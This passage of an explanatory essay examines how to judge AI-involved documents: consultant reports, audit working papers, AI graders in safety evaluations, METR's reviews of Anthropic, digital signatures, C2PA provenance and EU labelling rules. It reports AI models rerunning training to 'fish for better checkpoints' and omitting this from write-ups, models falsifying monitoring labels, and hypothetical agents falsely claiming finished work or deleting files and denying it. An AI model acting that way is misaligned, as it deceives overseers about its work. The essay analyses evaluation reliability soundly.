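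It would also help if someone other than the firm that wrote the report made that judgment, since a firm facing a refund has an interest in finding that its errors were harmless. The Western Australian government repeated an assurance it had been given, when it could have asked an independent economist to put the correct figures into the model and publish the result.

### What harmless errors reveal about the rest of a report

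A false reference shows that nobody looked it up, even when none of the report's findings depend on it. Most readers can't see how a firm built its model or cleaned its data. References are one of the few parts of a report they can check, so they use them to judge how careful the firm was elsewhere.

That reasoning worked well in Western Australia. The invented references alone might not have affected the findings, but Guardian Australia then checked the sums and found a gap of A$260 million. A cost-benefit analysis is mostly addition and subtraction, so a wrong total could change the result. If Deloitte used A$399 million in its model, it made that merger look A$260 million cheaper than its own figures implied (before any adjustment for when the costs would fall). If the model used the right costs and someone only miscopied the total into the appendix, the result would not change. Anyone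 with the spreadsheet could check which happened in a few minutes.

References are only a rough guide to the quality of the rest of a report, though. A consultant may check the model carefully and leave the bibliography to a chatbot, or do the reverse. In Wellington the known errors are in the numbers, so a reader who checked only that the sources existed might have missed them all.

Suspicion of AI can also hide better objections. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) describes how Andrew Deeks, the head of Murdoch University, ridiculed the Western Australian report. He had a strong motive, since his university could be merged against its will. Critics of the report complained about flawed assumptions, "nice round numbers" and references that looked AI-generated. Round numbers are weak evidence of anything, because an honest economist might round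 a quick estimate to avoid false precision. The assumptions deserve the most attention. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reports that studies of past mergers cast doubt on the benefits, which would be a problem for the plan even if every reference in the report were perfect.

### How an audit differs from a consultants' report

Readers can easily confuse audits with consultants' reports, partly because the same firms produce both. For a consultants' report, the client chooses the question and largely agrees the method with the firm. The firm may also limit what readers can rely on, as Deloitte did in the fine print of its Wellington report. The law requires a statutory audit, such as the yearly audit of a company's or a council's accounts, and the auditor has to follow professional standards.

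Those standards require a detailed record of the work, known as the working papers. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, which many countries use, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its main conclusions. The papers must identify the items the team tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it. The auditor must normally complete the file within 60 days of signing the report. After that, nobody may remove anything until the retention period ends, and anyone who adds something must record when and why.

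An auditor can therefore answer the claim that "a machine made it up" in detail. Suppose an auditor tests 200 of a city's 40,000 payments, finds that the city paid six of them twice, and estimates that it made about 1,200 double payments in all. The mayor dismisses the finding as an AI error.

The auditor can produce the six invoice numbers, the dates of both payments and the matching entries in the bank statements. The city has the same invoices and can check them. If it shows that one of the six was for a legitimate second delivery, the estimate falls from 1,200 to 1,000. If all six were invented, the finding is unsupported. The records show exactly how each payment affects the total, so nobody has to argue about how much a false item matters to the finding.

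The auditor should also admit how uncertain the estimate is. The sample had six double payments in 200, so the true number across the city could plausibly be anywhere from about 450 to 2,600. A mayor could reasonably object that this is too uncertain to justify a new payment system, and that objection would have nothing to do with AI.

Audited organizations also usually get a chance to object before publication. US government auditing standards require auditors to ask the responsible officials for their views and report them. If the city saw the six invoices in a draft and didn't dispute any, a claim after publication that AI had invented them would look like a pretext. An audited city therefore has far less excuse for a vague complaint than Seema Misra had when she blamed Horizon, which she could not inspect.

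The public can check less than the city can, because working papers are usually confidential. The auditor could publish a list of the six payments with private details removed, or ask another auditor to compare the report with the file. A regulator may also be able to inspect the papers. These checks would work just as well if the auditor had used AI to search the 40,000 payments, as long as a person then compared each result with the invoice and the bank record.

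People have falsified audit working papers without AI. In 2022 the British accounting regulator fined KPMG £14.4 million after staff gave the regulator's inspectors false information and documents about two audits, including one of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. The documents included minutes that staff had created after the event. An audit file is therefore most convincing where it can be traced to records the auditor didn't create, such as a bank's statement of what the city paid.

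## Can AI safety evaluations be dismissed because AI graders err?

Sometimes they can, and a few numbers about the grader usually show when. Suppose an outside evaluator gives a company's AI agent 5,000 test tasks and has another AI model, the grader, read the transcripts. The grader flags 8 percent of them because the agent seems to have claimed that it finished work it had not done. The company replies that AI makes things up, so the result means nothing. If the grader wrongly flags 5 percent of clean transcripts, the agent still made false claims in about 3.5 percent of the tasks. If it wrongly flags 8 percent, the agent may have made none. (The exchange is invented, and it illustrates a risk, not an established practice among AI developers.)

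### How AI enters an evaluation

An AI model can write the test tasks, grade the transcripts and draft the report. A badly written task may be impossible to finish, or unclear about what counts as finishing, so an agent that misunderstood the task can look like it made a false claim. A model that writes thousands of tasks may also repeat a few situations and miss the one in which the agent behaves worst. Still, the agent did produce its answer to each task. If the company thinks a task was unfair, anyone with the text can judge whether it was.

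An AI grader can flag a transcript that has no problem or miss a problem in one that does, and the headline percentage doesn't show either mistake. A model drafting the report can miscopy a number, leave out failed runs or describe a weak result as strong.

Unlike with the other errors, an evaluator can correct the overall figure for grading errors without knowing which transcripts the grader got wrong.

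### Correcting for a grader's errors

Epidemiologists faced this problem before AI graders existed. A medical test with false positives gives the wrong figure for how many people have a disease, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

Suppose people check the grader against transcripts they have read themselves and find that it flags 90 percent of those with a false claim and 5 percent of those without one. If 35 in every 1,000 transcripts contain a false claim, the grader correctly flags about 32 of them. It also wrongly flags about 48 of the other 965, which brings the total to the 80 flags per 1,000 that the evaluator saw.

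To work backwards from the flags, call *p* the share of transcripts that the grader flags, *s* the share of false claims it catches and *f* the share of clean transcripts it wrongly flags. If the true rate of false claims is θ, then *p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ). As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows, solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.08-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 0.035$$

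If the grader clears only 92 percent of clean transcripts, *f* is 0.08 and the estimate falls to zero, because the grader would flag 80 of every 1,000 transcripts even if the agent never made a false claim. The company's objection is therefore very strong against this grader but only reduces the estimate from the other, although the shares of clean transcripts they clear differ by just three percentage points.

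Even with the better grader, 48 of the 80 flags are false, because clean transcripts, like sound rulings, far outnumber bad ones. An evaluator who published the raw 8 percent would have made the problem look more than twice as large as it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that evaluators often publish the raw figure.

The correction doesn't always help the company. With this grader, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. If the agent made false claims in 60 percent of tasks, the grader would flag only 56 percent of all tasks, so correcting the figure would make the company look worse.

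### How many transcripts must people read?

The evaluator can only estimate *s* and *f* from transcripts that people have labeled. Suppose they labeled 200 clean transcripts and 200 with false claims. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate, calculated by the method Lee and colleagues recommend, would then run from zero to about 7 percent. The company could fairly say that the evaluator hasn't yet shown that the agent makes any false claims. With 2,000 clean transcripts instead of 200, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 5 percent.

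Labeling more bad transcripts would hardly change the interval, because when false claims are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which people can measure only on clean transcripts. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the labeling. In one of their examples, about 200 labels produce an interval ten percentage points wide. That is far too wide for behavior that occurs a few percent of the time, though it might be enough for comparing accuracy on an exam.

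For rare behavior, people can also read every transcript the grader flagged. In the invented evaluation, that means 400 transcripts, perhaps a week or two of work. They should find about 160 false claims if the better grader's figures are right, and none if the worse grader flagged only clean transcripts. The count is a minimum because it leaves out any false claims the grader missed, but the company can no longer dismiss it as an AI error.

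Some safety findings concern a single incident rather than a rate. If the evaluator reports that the agent once deleted a customer's files and then denied it, one genuine transcript and the matching computer log are enough to prove it. Even if an AI grader found the transcript, its error rate doesn't affect the finding, because people can check the evidence directly.

### What published checks of AI graders show

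Some evaluators publish the figures that the company would need. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI for robots and other physical systems responds to risks, had two experts score a sample of responses separately and then resolve their disagreements. In one part of the test, the two best AI graders on this measure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each passed 3 of the 51 responses that the experts failed, or 5.9 percent. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 16 percent. These errors make an AI model look safer than it is, so its developer would gain little by complaining about them.

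In other cases, the objection to AI grading is right. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI grader gave the same safety-risk label as a human in 72.2 percent of cases, less than the 79.6 percent it would have scored by giving every item the most common label. The grader didn't match the human's label on any of the 11 items the human had labeled as risky. One person wrote and labeled the items, so the human labels may contain mistakes too. But the grader had the advantage of seeing a description of the expected behavior for each item.

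An overall agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a grader is reliable. In the invented evaluation, a grader that never flagged anything would be right about 96.5 percent of the time. The problem is immediately visible in the correction formula, because *s* and *f* would both be zero and the formula would require dividing by zero.

AI graders that agree closely on one test may agree much less on another. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) used the same three AI graders on 200 responses in each of several scenarios. It measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.84 in one scenario, 0.72 in another and 0.44 in a third. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, since they may share a mistake.

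Human review can also make a finding disappear. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents ask permission when they should. Under a strict scoring rule, two of its measures were strongly negatively correlated across models (−0.76). After the researchers corrected the scores using two human reviewers' labels, the correlation shrank to −0.24, with an interval that included zero. They had only 14 to 18 checked actions per model and concluded that the corrected rates were too imprecise to rank the models. A developer placed near the bottom of such a ranking would be justified in rejecting it.

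The two reviewers were also imperfect. They agreed on whether an action was correct in 95.5 percent of 200 cases, but only because both marked nearly every action correct. They never agreed that an action was incorrect, and the researchers did not rely on these labels.

### When a correction points the wrong way

A grader's false-alarm rate may differ between two companies' models. Suppose the evaluator measured the false-alarm rate of 5 percent on company A's agent and then used the same grader on company B's. B's agent writes in a breezy style that the grader often mistakes for false claims, so the grader wrongly flags 8 percent of B's clean transcripts. In total, it flags 8 percent of A's transcripts and 9 percent of B's.

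| | Flagged | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with each agent's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Company B | 9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

If the grader's error rates on A's transcripts are applied to B, B looks worse than A, although it is actually about three times better. B's developer could challenge that result by asking whether anyone had checked the grader on B's transcripts, without attacking AI grading in general.

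Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. AI graders marked two models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. Fiedler measured each grader by *s* − *f*, where *s* is the share of correct answers it accepts and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. In biology, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' biology results with shared error rates confidently put the wrong model ahead. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report *s* − *f* separately for each model, with its uncertainty, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

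The formula also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labeled sample as on everything else. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 that include AI models falsifying monitoring labels, so an evaluator can't assume that every error is random.

### Can AI models judge research?

Grading a transcript against a clear rule is easier than judging the quality of safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined the harder task. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote a large set of safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

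Researchers often disagreed. The study estimates that another researcher would have shared a given preference only 53 percent of the time before the discussions. This rose to 68 percent afterwards for preferences held with strong confidence. The final test contains only 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on which estimated human agreement is 77 percent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs. Each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, and almost all the models scored too close to 50 percent to rule out chance.

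*TASTE* is a good reason not to let a model decide alone which safety research deserves money. *InsightPro* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of a newer model. Three experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the same 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 fields. Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 among the experts. But Astra matched the experts less well on soundness than they matched one another, and soundness was also the quality they agreed on least. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because rating ideas from many fields may be easier than choosing between two safety proposals.

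Neither study provides much evidence about the grader in the invented evaluation. Experts disagree about whether a proposal is promising, but they would rarely disagree about whether an agent claimed to have run a test that the log shows it did not run. The company would have a better case if the evaluator had asked the grader to rate how trustworthy the agent seemed on a scale of one to ten.

### AI write-ups that oversell results

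Even a report with accurate figures can mislead. Epoch AI, a research group, asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. It gave each model 3,000 hours on chips used to train AI. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither came close. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

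A safety report that presents only the best of many runs can be accurate in every sentence and still describe an improvement that doesn't exist. Suppose a company tries a training method that has no effect on how often its model makes false claims, and the measured rate varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 runs will on average show an improvement of nearly two points.

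Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Checking the citations and arithmetic wouldn't expose these omissions, so researchers had to check every result. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the gain from the human one, but only 15 percent after they allowed for its slower training and excluded the reruns. This test covered one task and two models, so it can't establish an error rate for AI-drafted reports. It does justify asking how many runs the researchers made and whether they have published them all.

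Who did the research matters less if other people can repeat the measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI models acted as the researchers, proposing training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of users. Public benchmarks measured the results. A skeptic with access to the trained models could rerun those benchmarks, and would learn more from that than from arguing about whether AI can do research.

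### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of how people used the model, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Its more serious objections were that the survey was too small, offered too few response options and provided little evidence about the overall risk.

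METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. A flaw in the evidence did not make the conclusion false, as with the invented references in consultants' reports.

Outside review can also reveal a problem that readers of the public report could not find. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed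 that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's longer investigation ran for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic gave it free use of AI, mostly for data analysis.

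A critic could therefore say that AI produced METR's estimate, but the published uncertainty is a better basis for criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main benchmark analysis put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Someone who thinks the estimate is too high should explain why the choices behind the lower figures are better.

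### What readers can't check

Outsiders can't examine much of METR's other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

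The presence or absence of redactions doesn't reliably show how strong a review is. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review with no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. They based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report and called it relatively lightweight. The redacted investigation drew on far more evidence.

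In a December 4 letter to a committee of the British House of Commons, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic has seen everything that it redacted, so its agreement makes a gross error in the hidden analysis less likely. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the conclusions were purely unwelcome, but an AI company may be glad to have an independent body confirm faster progress.

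In the letter, White also refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In the United States, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. Legislators who read the full report could at least say whether the redacted evidence supports the published estimate, even if they had to keep the details secret.

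## What can digital signatures and provenance records prove?

A digital signature can prove which institution issued a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the institution reasoned well, that its sources exist or that a person wrote the text. A provenance record adds a history of how the file was made, including any use of AI, but readers have to trust whoever signed that history. If the small-claims court had signed its ruling, the landlord could hardly call it a forgery, but could still say that a chatbot wrote it.

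### How a court would sign a ruling

The clerk's computer first runs the finished file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. If the landlord deleted one zero from the $3,400, the hash would change completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The court's software then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the court holds, to produce the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one. If *m* is the ruling, *H*(*m*) its hash and σ the signature, then

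$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}\bigl(k_{\text{private}},H(m)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}\bigl(k_{\text{public}},H(m),\sigma\bigr)=\text{true or false}$$

A stranger could generate a pair of keys and claim that they belong to the court, so readers also need a certificate, which links a public key to a named holder. Under the definition in GPO (2020), a policy of the US Government Publishing Office, a certificate must identify its holder and issuer and contain the public key, a serial number and its validity period. The issuer signs the certificate and usually has its own certificate from a higher authority. The reader's software has to check every link in this chain until it reaches an authority it already trusts, as GPO explains to its users.

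Next, the court sends a hash of the signature to an outside time-stamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result with its own key. If someone steals the court's private key in June, a time stamp from March still shows that the court signed the ruling before the theft. An outside service also would not have put a July 20 time stamp on the order that a Mississippi judge substituted on July 23.

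When the tenant emails the signed ruling to a neighbour, the neighbour's PDF program recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The program then checks the certificates and the time stamp, and should also check whether the authority has revoked any of the certificates. The neighbour still has to check that the signer's name is the court's, because the landlord could sign a forged ruling with his own key and the program would correctly report a valid signature.

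### Official documents with digital signatures

The U.S. Government Publishing Office (GPO) has released signed PDFs of federal laws since May 2007, first as a test and then, from March 2008, as a regular service. Other agencies can send it their own PDFs to sign, according to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*. If anyone alters a signed file, a red X appears next to GPO's seal. A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the document since GPO released it (GPO). GPO doesn't vouch for the quality of the law or for anything that happened to the text before GPO received it.

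The seal on a signed GPO document is only an image. GPO tells readers who want to add comments to a signed document to print it to a new PDF, and warns that the new file will show the seal but have no digital signature. A reader who checks only the seal could be fooled by a forgery as crude as the fake advisory from Mississippi's governor, which also had state seals.

More than twenty American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, a model law from 2011. If a state makes the electronic version of its laws official, the publisher must give readers a way to confirm that nobody has changed the text. Courts then presume that an authenticated copy is accurate. The model law doesn't prescribe a technology, and it lets each state decide whether to include court decisions.

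Court rulings are a large gap in the use of digital signatures. Many American orders end with "/s/" and the judge's typed name, which legally counts as a signature but which anyone can type. A certified copy from the clerk, which Rule 902 lets a party use without a witness, authenticates only one document at a time. It doesn't help the thousands of people who might see a copy of a famous ruling on social media.

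Agencies are also at an early stage with records of AI use. In *Content Credentials* (January 2025), the US Department of Defense advised organizations to start preparing for such records and noted that they work for text as well as photographs. C2PA, the coalition behind the main standard, published a non-technical guide for agencies and governments only in July 2026, alongside *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

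### What C2PA adds to a signature

That standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Version 2.4 appeared in April 2026. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains that a record starts with assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as which program edited it. A "claim" lists the assertions and ties them to the file through a hash, and the signer signs the claim. The record can be embedded in the PDF or stored elsewhere as a separate file.

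Every record must begin with an action showing that a program created a new file or opened an existing one. Later actions can give the time of each edit, the software used and a code for the source, such as a person or a generative model. An optional disclosure identifies the type of model and can add its name and the level of human oversight. The record can also contain the prompts, although C2PA warns that these may include personal information.

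A record can also mark which parts of a document AI produced. In C2PA's example, the record for a PDF report marks paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section as the work of an AI writing assistant. Suppose a paragraph on page 5 of the judge's ruling describes a garage that the apartment doesn't have, and the record marks only that paragraph as machine-written. The landlord could reasonably question page 5, but the tenant would have some evidence that a person wrote the other pages.

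That evidence is limited because the software can record only what it detects. If a clerk asked a chatbot for a paragraph in another window and retyped the answer, the word processor would record a human edit. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its statements are true. An entry that reports AI use is fairly credible, since a court has little reason to invent one, but a record of only human edits has to be taken on the court's word. Signing it still prevents the court from quietly changing its account later.

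| The landlord's claim | Signature alone | C2PA record signed by the court | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: the court never issued the ruling | Strong evidence that it did | Strong evidence that it did | The court's own file |
| Authorship: a machine wrote it or decided the case | No evidence | The court's account of its AI use | Notes, drafts and chat logs |
| Accuracy: a cited decision does not exist | No evidence | No evidence, but may suggest where to look first | Looking up the decision |

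Even if the Quebec arbitrator had signed his award and attached a perfect record of how he wrote it, his five sources would still not have existed. A signature also doesn't show that a person was present when the document was signed. Software can sign thousands of files overnight, and a clerk with the judge's key can sign a document the judge hasn't read.

### What happens to files without a signature

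Signing makes genuine files easier to trust, but it can make unsigned files harder to trust. Take 10,000 files, of which 99 percent are genuine, and suppose that nobody can sign a fake. If π is the share of fakes and *c* the share of genuine files with a signature, the chance that an unsigned file is genuine is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-c)}{(1-\pi)(1-c)+\pi}$$

| Share of genuine files signed | Genuine files left unsigned | Fakes | Chance that an unsigned file is genuine |
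|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |
| 95% | 495 | 100 | 83% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The number of fakes is the same in each row. Unsigned files become less credible because most of the genuine files are now signed. The number of genuine files under suspicion falls from 9,900 to 99, but each of those 99 is much more suspect than before.

This is a simple case of the model of the liar's dividend in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which also includes a detector. With *s* again the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine files that it wrongly flags, passing the detector multiplies the odds that an unsigned file is genuine by

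$$\frac{1-f}{1-s}$$

In the book's example, 30 percent of political recordings are fake and 90 percent of the genuine ones are signed. A detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. An unsigned recording that passes the detector has only a 69 percent chance of being genuine. If nobody signed recordings, that chance would be 96 percent.

The book treats this loss of credibility as how provenance is supposed to work, because it gives people a reason to sign. That is fair to a political campaign, which can buy suitable cameras and train its staff, but much less fair to someone who films a shooting on an old phone. Dashti argues that a missing credential can't be enough to reject evidence that victims, witnesses or journalists collect in a war zone with ordinary devices.

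Other people have good reasons not to sign. The World Privacy Forum points out that not all creators want to be identified. C2PA's rules let people remove some sensitive details and choose whether to take part, but a company that builds the standard into its products could override those choices. An employee who leaks a genuine audit might need to remove its signature and editing history to avoid being traced. The head of the audited body could then claim that a real audit would have been signed.

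The formula applies to a court's rulings only if *c* describes that court. If the small-claims court can't afford the technology and never signs anything, a missing signature is no evidence of forgery, even if every other court in the country signs its rulings. If the court signs everything, an unsigned copy deserves suspicion until somebody calls the clerk. That call can restore nearly all the credibility the ruling lost by being unsigned, but the person who filmed the shooting has no equivalent office to confirm the footage.

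The model also assumes that people adjust their beliefs as the formula prescribes. According to the book, most voters probably don't, and fakes may matter more as an excuse to disbelieve genuine recordings.

### Stolen keys and lost records

Someone can sign a fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid and a rival tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA standard makes checks for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns, so a tool can comply with it and still accept a stolen key.

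If 95 percent of the genuine files have signatures and a thief uses a stolen key to sign 10 of the 100 fakes, 99.9 percent of the signed files are still genuine. But a thief is unlikely to waste the key on a $3,400 deposit, so readers have more reason to check a signed document that would move a share price or free a prisoner.

Time stamps are supposed to limit the damage from a stolen signing key, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace a C2PA time stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. If a thief stole the court's key in June, the landlord could replace the March time stamp on the genuine ruling with one from August and claim that the thief had signed it. That objection would be specific enough for the court to answer from the docket.

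Signatures can also fail verification as they age. Golaszewski and colleagues tested an image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State. Its credentials passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. But US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and a court ruling about land may matter for decades. Archives can reduce this problem by adding new time stamps before the old certificates expire.

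Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for legal evidence, and say that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They object to how the standard uses cryptography, not to the cryptography itself, so their findings don't discredit every signed PDF. A court could reasonably attach C2PA records to its rulings now, as long as it also keeps the originals available for readers to compare.

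A provenance record is much easier to lose than to forge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that WhatsApp removes metadata by default, and a screenshot doesn't preserve any of the record. Someone who wants to discredit a signed ruling can therefore circulate an unsigned copy and ask why it has no signature. The best answer is a link to the signed version on the court's website. An attacker can also replace a record with one that makes different statements, which is another reason to check who signed it.

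### Labelling duties in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video those systems produce. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

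Technical work on marking AI output is behind schedule. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), notes that on December 2 the EU was still drafting common standards for marking and detection, and that Poland was the first member state to set up its enforcement body, which began work on October 28. A missing mark therefore proves very little. The text may come from a system that breaks the rules, or somebody may have retyped it. It may also predate the marking duty, since Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that companies don't have to mark earlier output.

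Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to add a visible label, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), such matters include public administration and the administration of justice. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking facts. A spelling check isn't enough, nor is a review by another AI system. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the reviewer signs off, the exception no longer applies.

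By that standard, a European judge who properly checked a chatbot's draft could publish the ruling without a label, but an opinion like the one Judge Neals withdrew, which nobody in his chambers had reviewed, would need one. (This assumes that a ruling counts as text published to inform the public, which the guidelines don't directly address.) A ruling without a visible label could therefore have been written without AI, or with AI and then checked. The rule won't satisfy a landlord who wants to know who wrote the ruling, but it is sensible because careful checking matters more to the tenant than who wrote the first draft.

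The duty to add machine-readable marks has no exception for text that a person has reviewed. A properly checked ruling could therefore still contain the chatbot's hidden mark, if the mark survived the move into the court's file. The landlord might find it and present it as proof that the judge had concealed something.

### Does a record of AI use give critics a pretext?

If a court publishes a record of its AI use, the landlord can say, "AI makes things up, and the court admits it used AI." That sounds stronger than the original complaint, even if the judge used AI only to find two genuine cases. Disclosure does have drawbacks. In one experiment, an AI label made articles seem less accurate, and an appeals court cited a Texas judge's openness about AI as a warning.

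Judge Wingate's case only partly supports the usual argument that staying silent about AI use does more harm than disclosing it if somebody later discovers the truth. The case went to another judge after he refused to explain his errors, but his order also contained invented parties and witnesses. Nobody knows how serious the consequences would have been if he had hidden his AI use in an otherwise sound order.

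A judge who thinks about only one ruling may be better off saying nothing. If discovery would cost ten times as much as disclosure, silence is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. The calculation is different for a whole court, because one discovery makes people doubt its denials about every other ruling. Suppose the court issues 300 AI-assisted rulings and each has a 1 percent chance of being found out. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one comes to light is

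$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

The court can also limit the doubt that disclosure causes by saying exactly how AI was used. Saying only "This ruling was prepared with AI" may lead people to doubt all six pages. If the court instead says that a research tool suggested the two appeal decisions and that the judge read both, the landlord can look up those decisions and has very little else to object to.

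Some records are too sensitive to publish because prompts may reveal confidential facts about the parties. The court could still save its prompts and drafts on the day of the ruling and publish only a time-stamped hash of them. If the landlord later produced real evidence that a chatbot had decided the case, the court could give the saved files to the appeal judges, who would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the files after the accusation. Judge Quinn had no such proof when he blamed human error for the mistakes in his ruling on Elon Musk's motion. The hash wouldn't show that the files were complete, though, since a clerk could have used a chatbot on a personal phone.

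## How can an institution that uses AI keep its decisions credible?

An institution that uses AI needs to check each decision before issuing it and keep proof of the check, so that it can answer a specific accusation with evidence. Court rules on AI direct judges to check its output but contain much less about keeping a record. A judge could follow most of these rules and still have no proof of the check to show a landlord who dismisses the ruling as an AI error.

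### What court rules require

Many judges already use AI. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) describes a survey sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. More than 60 percent of the 112 who replied said they used AI tools. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

| | AI use the rules accept | Checking | Disclosure | Stated penalty |
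|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Superior Court | A handful of tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini | A person must scrutinize the results | Required if AI content is a "substantial portion" of the work | None |
| California, staff and administrative work | Whatever each court's own policy allows | Reasonable steps to verify accuracy | Required only if AI produced the entire work | None |
| California, judges deciding cases | No list of permitted tasks | Judges should take reasonable steps to verify accuracy | Judges should consider it | None |
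| Quebec | Minor tasks, such as correcting language | Everything, against the original source | No duty | None |
| US federal courts | Use and experiments, but with a warning against letting AI decide cases | All AI output | Users should consider it | None made public |
| Australian judges | "Supportive uses", but not decision-making | Any AI research they rely on | Varies by court | Varies by court |

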